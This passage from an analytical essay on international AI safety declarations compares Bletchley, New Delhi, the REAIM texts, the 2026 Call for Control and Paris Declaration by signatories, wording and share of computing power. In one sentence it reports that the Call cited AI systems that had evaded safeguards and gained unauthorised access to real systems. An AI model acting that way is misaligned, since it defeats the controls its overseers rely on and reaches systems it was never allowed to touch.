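| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Joined | Absent | Absent |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The history of the Political Declaration suggests that a sponsor may drop a commitment to win signatures. In the February 2023 version, the United States asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. It removed that clause before relaunching the text in November with a first group of about 30 countries. It had also changed other wording and lobbied its allies, so the deletion may not explain why more states joined. China and Russia still did not join.

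The Seoul blueprint, which China did not join, included the nuclear clause again. Two months later, in Lima, China accepted a narrower sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was apparently willing to accept the principle in some form, but not in the Seoul text.

The A Coruña result was the opposite of a cascade. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit joined, and the United States, which had joined earlier, did not. Its change of government explains its own decision, but not why so many others held back. Some may have been reluctant to sign without the Americans at a time of strained relations, which would fit Granovetter's threshold model.

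According to CIGI, critics complained that the 2023 texts never defined "responsible AI". CIGI says a norm spreads more easily when important states find it acceptable, others can verify compliance, and someone can enforce it. Leaving the central term undefined makes the norm easier to accept, but it makes compliance almost impossible to verify because states have not agreed on what the term means. CIGI also warns of "norm signalling", in which a state adheres to a norm for show, to improve its reputation or gain a seat in the discussion.

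### What 89 countries agreed to at New Delhi

By 24 February 2026, 89 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to the list and Chinese translation in Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026). The list includes every country that took part in the Bletchley summit except Nigeria and Türkiye. It also includes Russia and Iran, which had endorsed none of the earlier summit texts.

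The two declarations differ most in how they treat danger:

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mainly frontier models | AI systems in general |
| Severity | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Potential safety or security problems, without examples |
| Shared risk | Risks "inherently international in nature" | No equivalent; cooperation should respect national sovereignty |
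| Companies | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Recognition of voluntary measures led by industry |
| Governments | Will cooperate and "as appropriate act" | Recognise the importance of policies that protect the public and allow innovation |
| Practical result | Support for a scientific research network | A voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice, the Trusted AI Commons |

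The Chinese text of the New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in only a few pages. The signatories mostly "note" or "recognise" projects that others may choose to join.

The New Delhi text, which 89 countries endorsed, is less useful for rhetorical entrapment than the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 endorsed. Few promises were lost between the two, since the Bletchley signatories had made very few. The larger loss was Bletchley's account of the danger. A critic can quote Bletchley against a signatory that withholds a test result, but would find almost nothing to quote in the New Delhi text.

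It is harder to show that the drafters made the text vague to attract more countries. India had its own reasons to concentrate on access and development, and might have chosen the same themes for a summit of twenty countries. The UN resolution of March 2024 also shows that every country can accept a fairly firm clause if it concerns human rights. The best evidence would be an early draft with a warning about catastrophic risk that some government later asked the drafters to remove, but no such draft appears to be public.

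The American endorsement suggests a trade-off, though, between gaining support and being specific about safety. American officials would probably have rejected a text that repeated the Bletchley warning, given what they had said about existential risk since the Paris summit. Vagueness about safety was probably necessary to win their support, but it was not enough, since the United States did not sign the Paris statement, which was also vague about safety.

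### The Call for Control

Seven months later, a smaller group asked for much more. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also signed. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan.

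The leaders made three demands in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
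3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

Here the substance of the commitment has spread along with the signatures. Ten of the first 20 countries, including Norway and South Africa, had not signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names, although the EU had signed for four of them. Governments that missed the first summit were now asking for compulsory tests, which no summit declaration had called for.

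The demands are still easier to make than to meet. Companies cannot make a test mandatory for themselves, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring one. The third demand begins with the word "explore" and depends on the kind of thresholds that ministers had planned to work on at Seoul but never produced. Few of the signatories have companies that build frontier models, so most would give up little if their demands succeeded, like the countries that renounced anti-satellite tests they had never carried out.

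The leaders mentioned neither Bletchley nor Seoul. They cited warnings from scientists and executives, and AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incidents that summer explain the timing better than any earlier declaration does.

Twenty-one countries had joined by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 2 November the number had risen to about 30, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), from the Slovak news site Teraz.sk.

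### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced another text, signed by companies as well as governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and did not include Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. It also had a tenth company, Sakana AI.

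The signatories named the dangers more fully than anyone had at New Delhi, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Some of their promises are specific enough to check. They promised that developers will build ways to shut down models, even during training and internal use, that policymakers will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and that both will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

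None of these promises has a deadline, and some have familiar gaps. A company can keep its promise by building a shutdown mechanism that it never uses. Signatories promise to comply strictly with the safety standards of "competent national authorities", which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate", the phrase that weakened the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier.

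Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, saying it was too weak on security and governance. It has signed the new text, which is much stronger on both. This makes its stated reason for refusing look more sincere, although a change in its relations with Washington could also explain the signature.

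### Whether the citations show a norm accumulating

If a norm were developing, governments would treat earlier commitments as settled and build on them. The Paris signatories seem to do this when they say earlier work "laid the groundwork". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control in that earlier work, but omits the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi declaration, which ten times as many countries backed. The drafters evidently found the narrower texts more useful.

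However, a citation costs nothing, and the drafters did not carry over everything they cited:

| Earlier commitment or demand | What the Paris signatories accepted |
|---|---|
| Seoul: companies set thresholds for intolerable risk and stop if they cannot stay below them | The means to shut models down, with no threshold for using them |
| Call: mandatory testing before release | Compliance with national standards, and independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
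| Call: shared reporting of serious incidents | Recognition of the value of shared reporting |
| Call: explore an international institution | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The later text is softer than the one it cites on every point. This may be partly because companies had to agree to sign it, whereas the Call made demands of companies that were not present. The Paris signatories also made promises that neither earlier text contained, such as the channels for whistleblowers. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out, possibly because Canada published an earlier draft.

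The signatories' records are another reason for caution. Five of the nine companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. One of them, Mistral, had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul by the summer of 2026. It could still join others in praising a commitment it had not kept, and none of them is known to have objected.

Following one government through successive texts is a fairer test. Canada signed at Bletchley, accepted the more precise description of severe risks at Seoul, and then endorsed two texts that said very little about severe risk, at Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. In the autumn of 2026 it joined both the Call and the new Paris Declaration. Its commitments became more specific, then less, then more again, following the host's agenda and the news more closely than its own earlier commitments. The G7 was just as inconsistent. Tanner and colleagues note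 that its ministers updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but that its leaders did not mention the process in their own texts a month later.

What a few governments are doing between summits is better evidence of accumulation. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and Britain agreed to explore closer cooperation on testing models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out that agreement, states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. These steps look like the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle and do not yet amount to a cascade.

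### The American and Chinese alternatives

Meanwhile, the two critical states have been recruiting members for their own groups. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a nonbinding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, including the EU. The State Department then offered funding for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a system to speed shipments through Panama's ports.

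China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is expected to have its headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to innovate together. China's wider programme includes safety, but most members are probably more interested in access to technology.

Both groups offer governments something they want in return for joining. The safety texts mostly offer a chance to be seen as responsible, which is a weaker incentive for a poor country with no AI industry. This helps explain why governments ranked capacity-building first at the UN. The Call seems to respond to this problem by promising to manage risks "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI.

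States can belong to these groups and still support AI safety. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and the Call for Control in September. Most governments do not have to choose between the two yet, but they would if, for example, the Call's supporters demanded tests that delayed American products.

### Counting states and counting computing power

The simplest test is whether a text has passed the one-third mark, about 64 countries. To account for critical states, the table below also weights each text by its supporters' share of computing power. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent and China 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries.

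| Text or group | Countries | Share of UN members | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions, 2024 | 193 | 100% | 100% |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 15% | At least 90% |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 89 | 46% | At least 90% |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | 18% | At most 10% |
| Call for Control, November 2026 | About 30 | 16% | At most 10% |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | 5% | At most 10% |
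| Pax Silica, June 2026 | 23 and the EU | 12% | At least 75% |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 | 15% | At least 15% |

The New Delhi declaration easily passes both tests, but its signatories adopted no rule that could reach a tipping point. The texts with real demands fail both tests. The Call for Control gained about ten countries in its first six weeks. At that pace it would reach 64 around the end of March 2027, but growth may well slow because the keenest governments usually join first. Even if every country except the United States and China joined, the Call would cover only about 10 percent of the computing power.

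Signatures are also a poor measure of how far the norm has spread, and counting laws would be better. The 27 EU members and South Korea, which make up 15 percent of UN members, all require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the EU countries adopted their rules through a single law, so counting them as 27 separate decisions exaggerates the norm's spread.

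Weighting by computing power also has faults, two of which make the safety texts look weaker than they are. It ignores companies' own commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft control much of the American capacity, and all three signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not. Their promises could change how they run their models, at least while the promises are not too expensive to keep. The measure also ignores control over supplies. The Netherlands has few supercomputers, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A group that includes the Netherlands, Japan and the EU's large market has more influence over developers than its 10 percent of computing power suggests, if it is willing to use that influence. So far none of these governments has made access to chips or customers depend on the kind of safety tests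 the Call demands.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members and would have to agree to any joint text, so the negotiations should show how much of the Paris wording each will accept.
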